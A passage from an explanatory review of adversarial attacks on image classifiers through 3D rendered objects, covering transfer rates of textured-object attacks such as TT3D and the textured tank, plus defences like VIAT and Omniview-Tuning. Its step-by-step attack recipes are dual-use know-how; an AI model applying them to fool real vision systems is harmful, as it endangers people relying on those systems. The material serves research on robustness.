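| DenseNet-169 | 92.9% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 90.5% | 3.4% | 96.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 97.0% | 12.7% | 86.9% |
| MobileNet | 76.8% | 5.5% | 92.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74.4% | 0.9% | 98.8% |
| NASNet | 91.1% | 11.5% | 87.4% |
| NASNet Mobile | 60.7% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.4% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
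| ResNet-50 v2 | 56.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.3% | 1.5% | 98.2% |
| ResNet-101 v2 | 73.8% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 72.6% | 1.1% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-152 v2 | 81.5% | 0.8% | 99.0% |
| VGG-16 | 29.8% | 0% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 32.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Xception | 86.3% | 7.5% | 91.3% |

Errors on the original tank cannot explain these results. The paper's 18 test networks include the ordinary DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3 from the ensemble, but average accuracy is about 3% with or without them. Inception-v3 resisted the attack better than most networks outside the ensemble. Five of the ensemble's six networks were ResNets or DenseNets, and other members of those two families were correct at most 3.4% of the time, so similar design may have helped the attack transfer.

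The table counts any wrong answer as a success, although the search was for a particular label, so it does not show how often networks classified the tank as an "ostrich". It also covers only one object. An odd paint scheme alone might fool networks. Pestana and colleagues partly checked this by wrapping a photograph of a banana around the tank, and most of the top answers were still "tank". However, they tested only a few views against four backgrounds, and random patterns of equal strength would have been a better control.

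The benefit of each component is less certain. The paper reports that adding adversarially trained networks made the textures more realistic and more transferable, but supports this with examples instead of success rates. For backgrounds, it reports an average accuracy of 1.91% when the search included them and 13.03% when it did not.

The second number appears to be a mistake. The six textures made without backgrounds average about 3.1% in the table above, and including the unaltered tank as a seventh case raises the average to about 13%. With the tank excluded, adding backgrounds lowers the average from 3.1% to 1.9%, about a tenth of the published difference.

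### Tying neighbouring colours together

TT3D, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses only one source network but limits how the texture can change. It starts from a few photographs of an object, to which it fits a neural radiance field, and then extracts a triangle mesh. The colour c of a point x on the surface comes from two parts in sequence:

c = M(G(x))

G is a three-dimensional grid that stores a list of numbers for each region of space, and M is a small neural network that turns those numbers into a colour.

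1. It renders the object from a random viewpoint, with random changes of distance, contrast and sharpness, as in EOT.
2. It computes the loss for the target label on ResNet-101 or DenseNet-121.
3. It adds penalties for visible changes of colour, for vertices that move far, and for a rough or distorted surface.
4. It changes the grid and the small network, and also moves the vertices directly.

A direct attack changes the colour of each vertex separately. In TT3D, one change to the grid alters a whole neighbourhood, and one change to the small network can alter colours all over the object. Huang and colleagues argue that this avoids the overfitting of direct attacks.

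The experiment used 100 objects from 30 categories, with target labels chosen at random and 100 random rendered views of each object. An attack counted as successful only if the network predicted the exact target label, so ordinary classification errors barely inflate these rates.

| Tested network | Attack computed on ResNet-101 | Attack computed on DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.9% | 71.0% |
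| ResNet-101 | 89.0% (source) | 51.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 59.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.1% | 96.7% (source) |
| VGG-16 | 58.3% | 57.6% |
| VGG-19 | 51.5% | 50.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 43.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 58.7% | 40.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 57.7% | 45.1% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 69.8% | 55.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 55.8% | 36.5% |

The next table shows what happened without each component. The "unseen" columns average the ten networks that played no part in the search.

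| Version of the attack | ResNet-101 itself | Unseen | DenseNet-121 itself | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| Vertices stay in place | 91.6% | 61.1% | 94.3% | 44.7% |
| Grid changes, small network does not | 80.9% | 52.9% | 89.6% | 31.9% |
| Small network changes, grid does not | 56.9% | 33.0% | 58.0% | 19.4% |
| Vertex colours and positions changed directly | 99.9% | 3.3% | 99.1% | 2.2% |

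The direct attack fooled its source network from nearly every viewpoint but almost never fooled other networks. An attack can therefore work across viewpoints without transferring between networks. However, the comparison may exaggerate TT3D's advantage. The direct attack is a modified version of the one by Xiao and colleagues, with no limit on colour changes. Their original penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels would have discouraged fine noise and might have improved transfer.

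Shape contributes only 4 to 6 points on average. Huang and colleagues found that shape changes alone rarely produced an arbitrary target label when the object had to look natural. Changing only the small network gave a much weaker attack even on the source, so overfitting does not fully explain that attack's low transfer.

Naturalness also trades off against transfer. When the penalties had a tenth of their usual weight, most success rates for attacks on ResNet-101 exceeded 80%, but the objects looked less natural. At ten times the usual weight, every rate was still above 30%.

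### From CNNs to transformers

These attacks transferred to transformers almost as well as to other CNNs. For attacks computed on ResNet-101, success fell from 89.0% on the source to an average of 66.0% on the eight unseen CNNs and 62.8% on the two transformers. For attacks computed on DenseNet-121, it fell from 96.7% to 52.4% on the unseen CNNs and 45.8% on the transformers.

Some of the CNNs are closely related to the source network. Without the ResNets and DenseNet-121, the remaining five CNNs average 56.3% for attacks computed on ResNet-101 and 47.5% for attacks computed on DenseNet-121. The transformers do worse than these five against the ResNet-101 attacks and about as badly against the DenseNet-121 attacks. Swin-B was easier to fool than any of the five with the ResNet-101 attacks, while ViT-B/16 was the hardest of all the networks to fool with the DenseNet-121 attacks.

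This is evidence against explaining transfer mainly by features that only CNNs have. It fits the idea that CNNs and transformers learn similar cues from similar data. However, two transformers are too few to represent all transformers, and one of them, Swin, processes images in small windows, which makes it somewhat more like a CNN. All the tested networks date from 2021 or earlier.

### Other renderers and other tasks

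When Huang and colleagues redrew their objects in two other programs, MeshLab and Blender, the attacks were clearly less successful. For attacks computed on ResNet-101, average success on the ten unseen networks fell from 65.4% to 48.7% in MeshLab and 47.9% in Blender. For DenseNet-121, it fell from 51.1% to 39.2% and 35.3%. The researchers nevertheless concluded that success did not fall significantly. The attacks lost roughly a quarter to a third of their success when both the network and the renderer were new, but they still succeeded far more often than the direct attack did with the original renderer.

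The two transformers followed the same pattern. With ResNet-101 as the source, Swin-B gave the target label 54.7% of the time in MeshLab and 50.0% in Blender, and ViT-B/16 gave it 45.8% and 48.2%. Results for 3D-printed copies on unseen networks ranged from about 21% to 90%, depending on the network and background. These tests used only ten objects for each source.

The attacks also affected models built for other tasks. BLIP, a captioning model, included the target label in 32.3% of its captions. A detector that searches for objects named in a text prompt found the target in 76.9% of cases. The caption test is harder because BLIP must produce the label itself, while the detector is given the label and only has to match it to the image. It would therefore be useful to know how often the detector also finds that label on unaltered objects.

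### Rendered objects as practice for pixel attacks

Rendering can also help an ordinary pixel attack transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (Byun, Cho and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that people can recognise a clear picture printed on a cup or cushion, even though the surface bends it and the light changes its colours. If an altered picture really resembles the target class to a network, the network should recognise it on such an object too. Each round of the search for such a picture has five steps.

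1. The program picks a package, a pillow or a book at random and pastes the current altered picture onto its surface.
2. It chooses a random camera angle, distance and lighting.
3. It renders the object in front of a random background.
4. The source network classifies the rendering, and the gradient for the target label passes back through the renderer to the flat picture.
5. The program changes the flat picture slightly, keeping every pixel value within 16 steps of the original.

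After 300 rounds, the attacker no longer needs the objects and submits only the flat picture. The procedure resembles EOT, but it is meant to fool other networks, and the finished picture does not have to work on a real object.

Byun and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures with four source networks, each against nine unseen CNNs. The table shows how often, on average, the attacks produced the target label. The second column gives the rate for the best earlier method for each source, and the third gives the rate when the rendered objects are combined with several existing techniques.

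| Source network | Best earlier method | With rendered objects |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48.5% | 60.8% |
| VGG-16 | 25.4% | 45.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.5% | 29.9% |

Transfer between networks was still asymmetric. Attacks on ResNet-50 produced the target label on Inception-v3 74.5% of the time, but only 34.0% in the other direction. Two of the nine test networks were adversarially trained, and no attack produced the target label on either of them more than 8.7% of the time. Pestana and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a source of attacks, so the two papers do not conflict.

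Varying the viewpoint accounts for much of the gain. With Inception-v3 as the source and a pillow as the only object, the success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 8.1% with camera angles of up to 5 degrees to 31.6% with angles of up to 35 degrees, then fell slightly at 45. Keeping the camera at a fixed distance reduced the rate to 23.4%, while replacing the random-pixel background with plain black reduced it only to 28.1%. A ball was much less useful as the object than a pillow or a book, and using three well-chosen objects worked better than using all six that Byun and colleagues tried.

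The direct attack on 3D objects used varied views but still reached at most 8.7% on any unseen network. The limits on the two attacks may explain the difference. Byun and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by only 16 steps, while the direct attack could repaint every vertex in any colour. With that much freedom, a search can find a noisy pattern that works from every side but only on one network.

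## Does training on rendered scenes remove the weakness?

Training on misleading scenes makes a network much harder to fool with similar scenes of the same objects. It helps less with new objects and even less with real photographs, and no experiment so far has removed the weakness entirely.

The method is a form of adversarial training. Write W for the network's weights, sᵢ for the i-th scene, yᵢ for its true label and L for the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The aim is

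min over W of Σᵢ max over Δ of L( f_W(r(sᵢ + Δ)), yᵢ )

In the inner search, the attacker looks for the change Δ that misleads the network most. The outer search is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those scenes. In practice, a program attacks the current network, renders the scenes that mislead it, mixes them with ordinary photographs, and trains the network on both for a while, using the correct labels. The program then has to attack again, because scenes that fooled the network before this training may not fool it afterward.

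### Thirty objects and seven new ones

Alcorn and colleagues tried a simple version of this training on AlexNet, without a second round of attacks. For each of their 30 objects, they took 1,350 random poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, trained on 1,300 and kept 50 for checking. They added 30 new labels for these pictures to ImageNet's 1,000, and counted either the new label or the original one as correct. For the main test, they drew a million random poses of each object. They did the same for seven new objects, each from the same class as one of the 30.

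| Median over objects | Ordinary AlexNet | Retrained AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, 30 training objects | 99.67% | 6.7% |
| Errors, 7 new objects | 99.81% | 89.2% |
| Errors with probability above 0.7, training objects | 87.8% | 1.9% |
| Errors with probability above 0.7, new objects | 48.2% | 33.3% |

The test poses were new even for the training objects, so the network did more than memorise individual pictures. It learned to recognise one particular school bus from almost any side, but a second school bus was harder to recognise than it should have been if the network had learned how school buses in general look from below. The retraining set had only one 3D model per class. Even with thirteen hundred pictures of one bus in many poses, the network could not distinguish the features that all school buses share from the details of that model's paint.

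The network may not have needed to learn much about shape. Alcorn and colleagues point out that the retraining pictures all had the same grey background, which could separate them from ImageNet's photographs, and that features other than geometry might be enough to tell 30 objects apart. A network could learn that a grey background means one of the 30 new labels and then choose among them by colour. Recognising the background would also help a little with new objects, because a random choice among 30 labels is right 3.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for 1,000 labels. Part of the rise from 0.19% to 10.8% correct may therefore have nothing to do with pose.

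Retraining seems to have preserved accuracy on ordinary photographs, since the retrained network scored 56.5% on ImageNet, which is about normal for AlexNet. Alcorn and colleagues suspected that training on many more objects would improve the results on unfamiliar ones, but realistic 3D models were expensive and they knew of no suitable public collection.

### Oranges under a projector

Liu and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes in lighting instead of pose, and tested it on real photographs. The network was a WideResNet, a type of CNN. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and added 100 renderings of oranges, about 0.17% of the training set. One version of the training gave the oranges random lighting. Another recomputed the lighting in each pass through the data to mislead the current network.

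They then photographed real oranges in a laboratory while projecting different patterns of light onto them. The table gives average accuracy on the 500 photographs for five networks trained in each way.

| Training set | Accuracy on the orange photographs |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 randomly lit renderings | 40.4% |
| With 100 adversarially lit renderings | 65.8% |

Random lighting brought a gain of about 36 percentage points, and the search for misleading lighting added another 25. These effects on photographs are impressive for so few renderings, since photographs differ from renderings in many ways besides the light. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on CIFAR-100's own test pictures, so the improvement did not visibly reduce accuracy there.

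But oranges were the only objects in both the added pictures and the test. A network that had become more likely to answer "orange" for anything round on a plain background would also have scored higher. The steady 77% shows that the networks did not overuse the label on ordinary pictures, but they may still have overused it on pictures like those from the laboratory. Photographs of apples under the same projector would have shown whether they did.

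The projected patterns were not designed to fool these networks either, so the photographs measure tolerance of strange lighting rather than resistance to an attacker. The evidence on resistance comes from the training, where small changes of light misled the network early on. Later the search needed dramatic changes to mislead it, and sometimes failed within its limit of 30 rounds. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

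### Training against the worst viewpoints

A later method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), used far more objects. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* describes a collection of 1,000 3D models, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. In each category, nine models were for training and one was for testing.

VIAT's inner search extends ViewFool by giving the distribution of harmful viewpoints 15 peaks instead of one, so it can cover several harmful regions at once. Two shortcuts make repeated attacks affordable:

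- After the first pass, the search updates the viewpoints of only one object per category in each pass.
- An object sometimes borrows the harmful viewpoints of another object in its category. Four sofas, for example, misled a ResNet-50 from similar angles.

Borrowing also keeps the viewpoints varied, because the search otherwise tends to settle on fewer viewpoints late in training. Each rendering goes into the training mix with 32 ImageNet photographs.

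The next table compares VIAT with simpler ways of adding renderings. "Harmful views" are the ones the 15-peak search finds for the test objects.

| Training pictures | ResNet-50: photographs | ResNet-50: harmful views | ViT-B/16: photographs | ViT-B/16: harmful views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With renderings from common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
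| With renderings from random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| With renderings from harmful viewpoints (VIAT) | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

Ordinary accuracy falls by at most about a third of a percentage point. For ResNet-50, random viewpoints account for roughly half of VIAT's gain. They help but are not enough, which agrees with Madan and colleagues' result for networks trained on evenly spread camera positions.

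VIAT's protection carried over to new objects much better than AlexNet's did. Training on nine objects per category instead of one would explain this, as Alcorn and colleagues had predicted, but the tests also differ in other ways. VIAT's networks chose among 100 labels, and the viewpoints covered only the upper half of the space around each object, which excludes a bus seen from underneath. The paper's main text also doesn't make clear whether the search for harmful viewpoints was rerun on each retrained network. If it reused viewpoints found for the original network, a new search might find more harmful ones. Even on the published figures, ResNet-50 misclassifies 40% of the harmful views after VIAT training.

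On other collections the gains for ResNet-50 are mostly small.

| Test pictures | Photographs only | With random viewpoints | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual poses) | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| CO3D (objects from many sides) | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |
| OOWL (objects from many sides) | 51.41% | 51.24% | 52.13% |
| MIRO (objects from many sides) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |

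Accuracy on everyday videos of five kinds of object rose by between 0.5 and 5.5 percentage points. Nobody chose these videos to be as hard as possible, so there was less room for improvement than on the harmful views. That can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy on chairs had plenty of room to improve but rose only from 38.82% to 39.75%. The network may have learned partly how to handle odd viewpoints and partly how to handle renderings.

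All these tests search for harmful viewpoints, and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. A companion paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), therefore adds a method for certifying a network's robustness to viewpoint changes and uses it to compare VIAT with standard training.

### Vision-language models

*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applies the idea to CLIP and BLIP, two families of vision-language model. A CLIP model has one network for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. To classify a picture, the model picks the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's. A bus on its roof should therefore get nearly the same embedding as one on its wheels.

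The training set contains frames from real videos and renderings of 24,495 3D objects in more than 1,600 categories, with each object shown from 100 random viewpoints. A captioning model writes a caption for every picture. That model also misidentifies objects from odd angles, so the researchers put the correct category in its instructions.

Training then has two goals. One is the usual goal for such models, to bring each picture's embedding close to that of its caption. The other concerns the views of a single object. Write z_ij for the embedding of view j of object i, and cᵢ for a weighted average over all the object's views. The program finds the five views farthest from cᵢ and adds a penalty for each:

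max( d(z_ij, cᵢ) + m, 0 )

where d is the distance between embeddings and m is a fixed margin. Choosing the five worst views takes the place of the attack. It is much cheaper than VIAT's search, because the program only has to pick from finished pictures, but it cannot discover a harmful viewpoint that nobody rendered. To protect what the models already know, training leaves the text network alone and adjusts less than 5% of the parameters.

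The table shows accuracy before and after tuning. ImageNet-V+ consists of renderings from viewpoints that VIAT's search found harmful, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's categories.

| Test | OpenCLIP, small (ViT-B/32) | OpenCLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | MetaCLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | BLIP (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | 37.1% → 59.5% | 53.2% → 69.8% | 66.4% → 75.4% | 36.8% → 54.8% |
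| MIRO | 33.0% → 35.4% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 48.1% → 46.4% | 27.0% → 31.5% |
| OOD-CV, unusual poses | 46.9% → 52.8% | 52.4% → 57.3% | 58.9% → 57.0% | 50.8% → 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 66.5% → 67.8% | 75.2% → 77.3% | 79.1% → 77.7% | 52.9% → 61.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8% → 65.0% | 83.7% → 79.2% | 84.1% → 84.0% | 67.0% → 66.6% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.0% → 50.3% | 74.5% → 71.3% | 81.8% → 77.0% | 64.3% → 57.4% |

*Omniview-Tuning* describes the models as keeping their ImageNet performance, but the tuning set included ImageNet's training photographs, so ImageNet is the test least likely to reveal a loss. On tests further from the tuning data, the small OpenCLIP model lost almost 11 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, while the larger models lost less.

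The gains on ImageNet-V+ may also overstate the improvement. The tuning set draws on the 3D collection that VIAT introduced, and the 1,000 objects in ImageNet-V+ seem to come from it too. Unless the researchers excluded those objects from tuning, the models had already seen many of them from other angles. The results on MIRO and OOD-CV were more modest. Three of the models gained 2 to 8 points, while MetaCLIP, the most accurate of the four on ImageNet-V+ before tuning, became slightly worse on both.

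### Does resistance to pixel attacks carry over?

One direct test suggests that training against pixel attacks does little against harmful viewpoints. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* ran 40 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-V+ and reports that those with ordinary adversarial training on altered pixels performed poorly. The best of the 40, a large transformer, reached 29.37% accuracy, so the adversarially trained networks scored no higher than that. A ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT reached 75.49%, although it had probably trained on other views of many of the same objects.

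This is unsurprising, because moving an object can change pixels by large amounts. When the yellow bus in the earlier example shifts sideways by one pixel, each colour value at the two ends of the bus changes by about 74 steps on the 0–255 scale, if the change is spread evenly over red, green and blue. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 16 steps is not guaranteed to classify the shifted picture correctly, and turning the bus around changes far more pixels.

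For small changes in shading, resistance to pixel attacks and resistance to rendered-scene attacks should overlap. Zeng and colleagues capped the pixel changes, so all the misleading pictures from their learned renderer lie inside a pixel norm-ball of 18 steps. A network that resisted every pixel attack of that size would therefore resist them all. But adversarial training usually gives only partial resistance, so the benefit would have to be measured.

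In the other direction, even perfect resistance to a scene attack can leave a classifier open to pixel attacks. Take the earlier example of three pixels under one lamp of strength L, with brightnesses of 0.4L, 0.2L and 0.6L, and suppose that training against changes of light has produced the margin

margin = 10p₁ − 5p₂ − 5p₃ + 0.1

The effects of the lamp now cancel, since 4L − L − 3L = 0. The margin stays at 0.1 however bright the lamp is, so no change of light can fool the classifier. But an attacker who controls the pixels can lower the first and raise the other two by 0.005 each, which reduces the margin by 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, to zero. Before the training, the attacker had to change each pixel by 0.0053.

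Experiments on real networks offer some indirect support. Zeng and colleagues easily fooled networks by altering pixels, even though those networks had already been trained on thousands of renderings. The renderings showed ordinary scenes rather than adversarial ones, so this was not a test of adversarial training, but it does show that training on ordinary renderings does not protect a network against altered pixels.

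### Fitting a scene and drawing it again

Zeng and colleagues suggest a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans up the picture instead. It has three steps.

1. The defender searches for a scene s′ whose rendering is as close as possible to the incoming picture x.
2. The renderer draws that scene, which gives r(s′).
3. The classifier labels r(s′) and never sees x.

If an image is a rendering plus a pixel pattern that no scene could produce, fitting a scene to the image and rendering that scene removes the pattern. When Zeng and colleagues tried this on AlexNet, the wrong label rarely remained, but they already had the original scene and were looking for a change to it. A defender has only the image and must infer the object's shape, the lighting and the camera position from it. Any mistake in these could itself cause a wrong label.

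Fitting a scene to the incoming picture and rendering it again doesn't remove an attack made in the scene itself. The incoming picture is then x = r(s + Δ), which the renderer can draw exactly. A perfect fit finds s + Δ, or another scene that looks identical, and rendering it gives x again, so the classifier makes the same mistake. Improving the fit doesn't help, because it reproduces the attack more accurately.

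The defender could allow only plausible scenes, for example by requiring smooth surfaces, and this might remove small dents. It would not exclude a bus lying on its roof or lit by a low sun, since both scenes are plausible and a classifier ought to recognise the bus in them.

Choosing the scene parameters is also difficult, even when defending against pixel attacks. A renderer that can colour every point on the surface separately would reproduce the pixel pattern as paint on the object. A renderer that uses a single colour for the whole object can't reproduce the pattern, but it also can't draw the lettering on a real school bus. Zeng and colleagues suggest the defence for future research, and they did not test it against an attacker who knows about it and includes the fitting step in the search.
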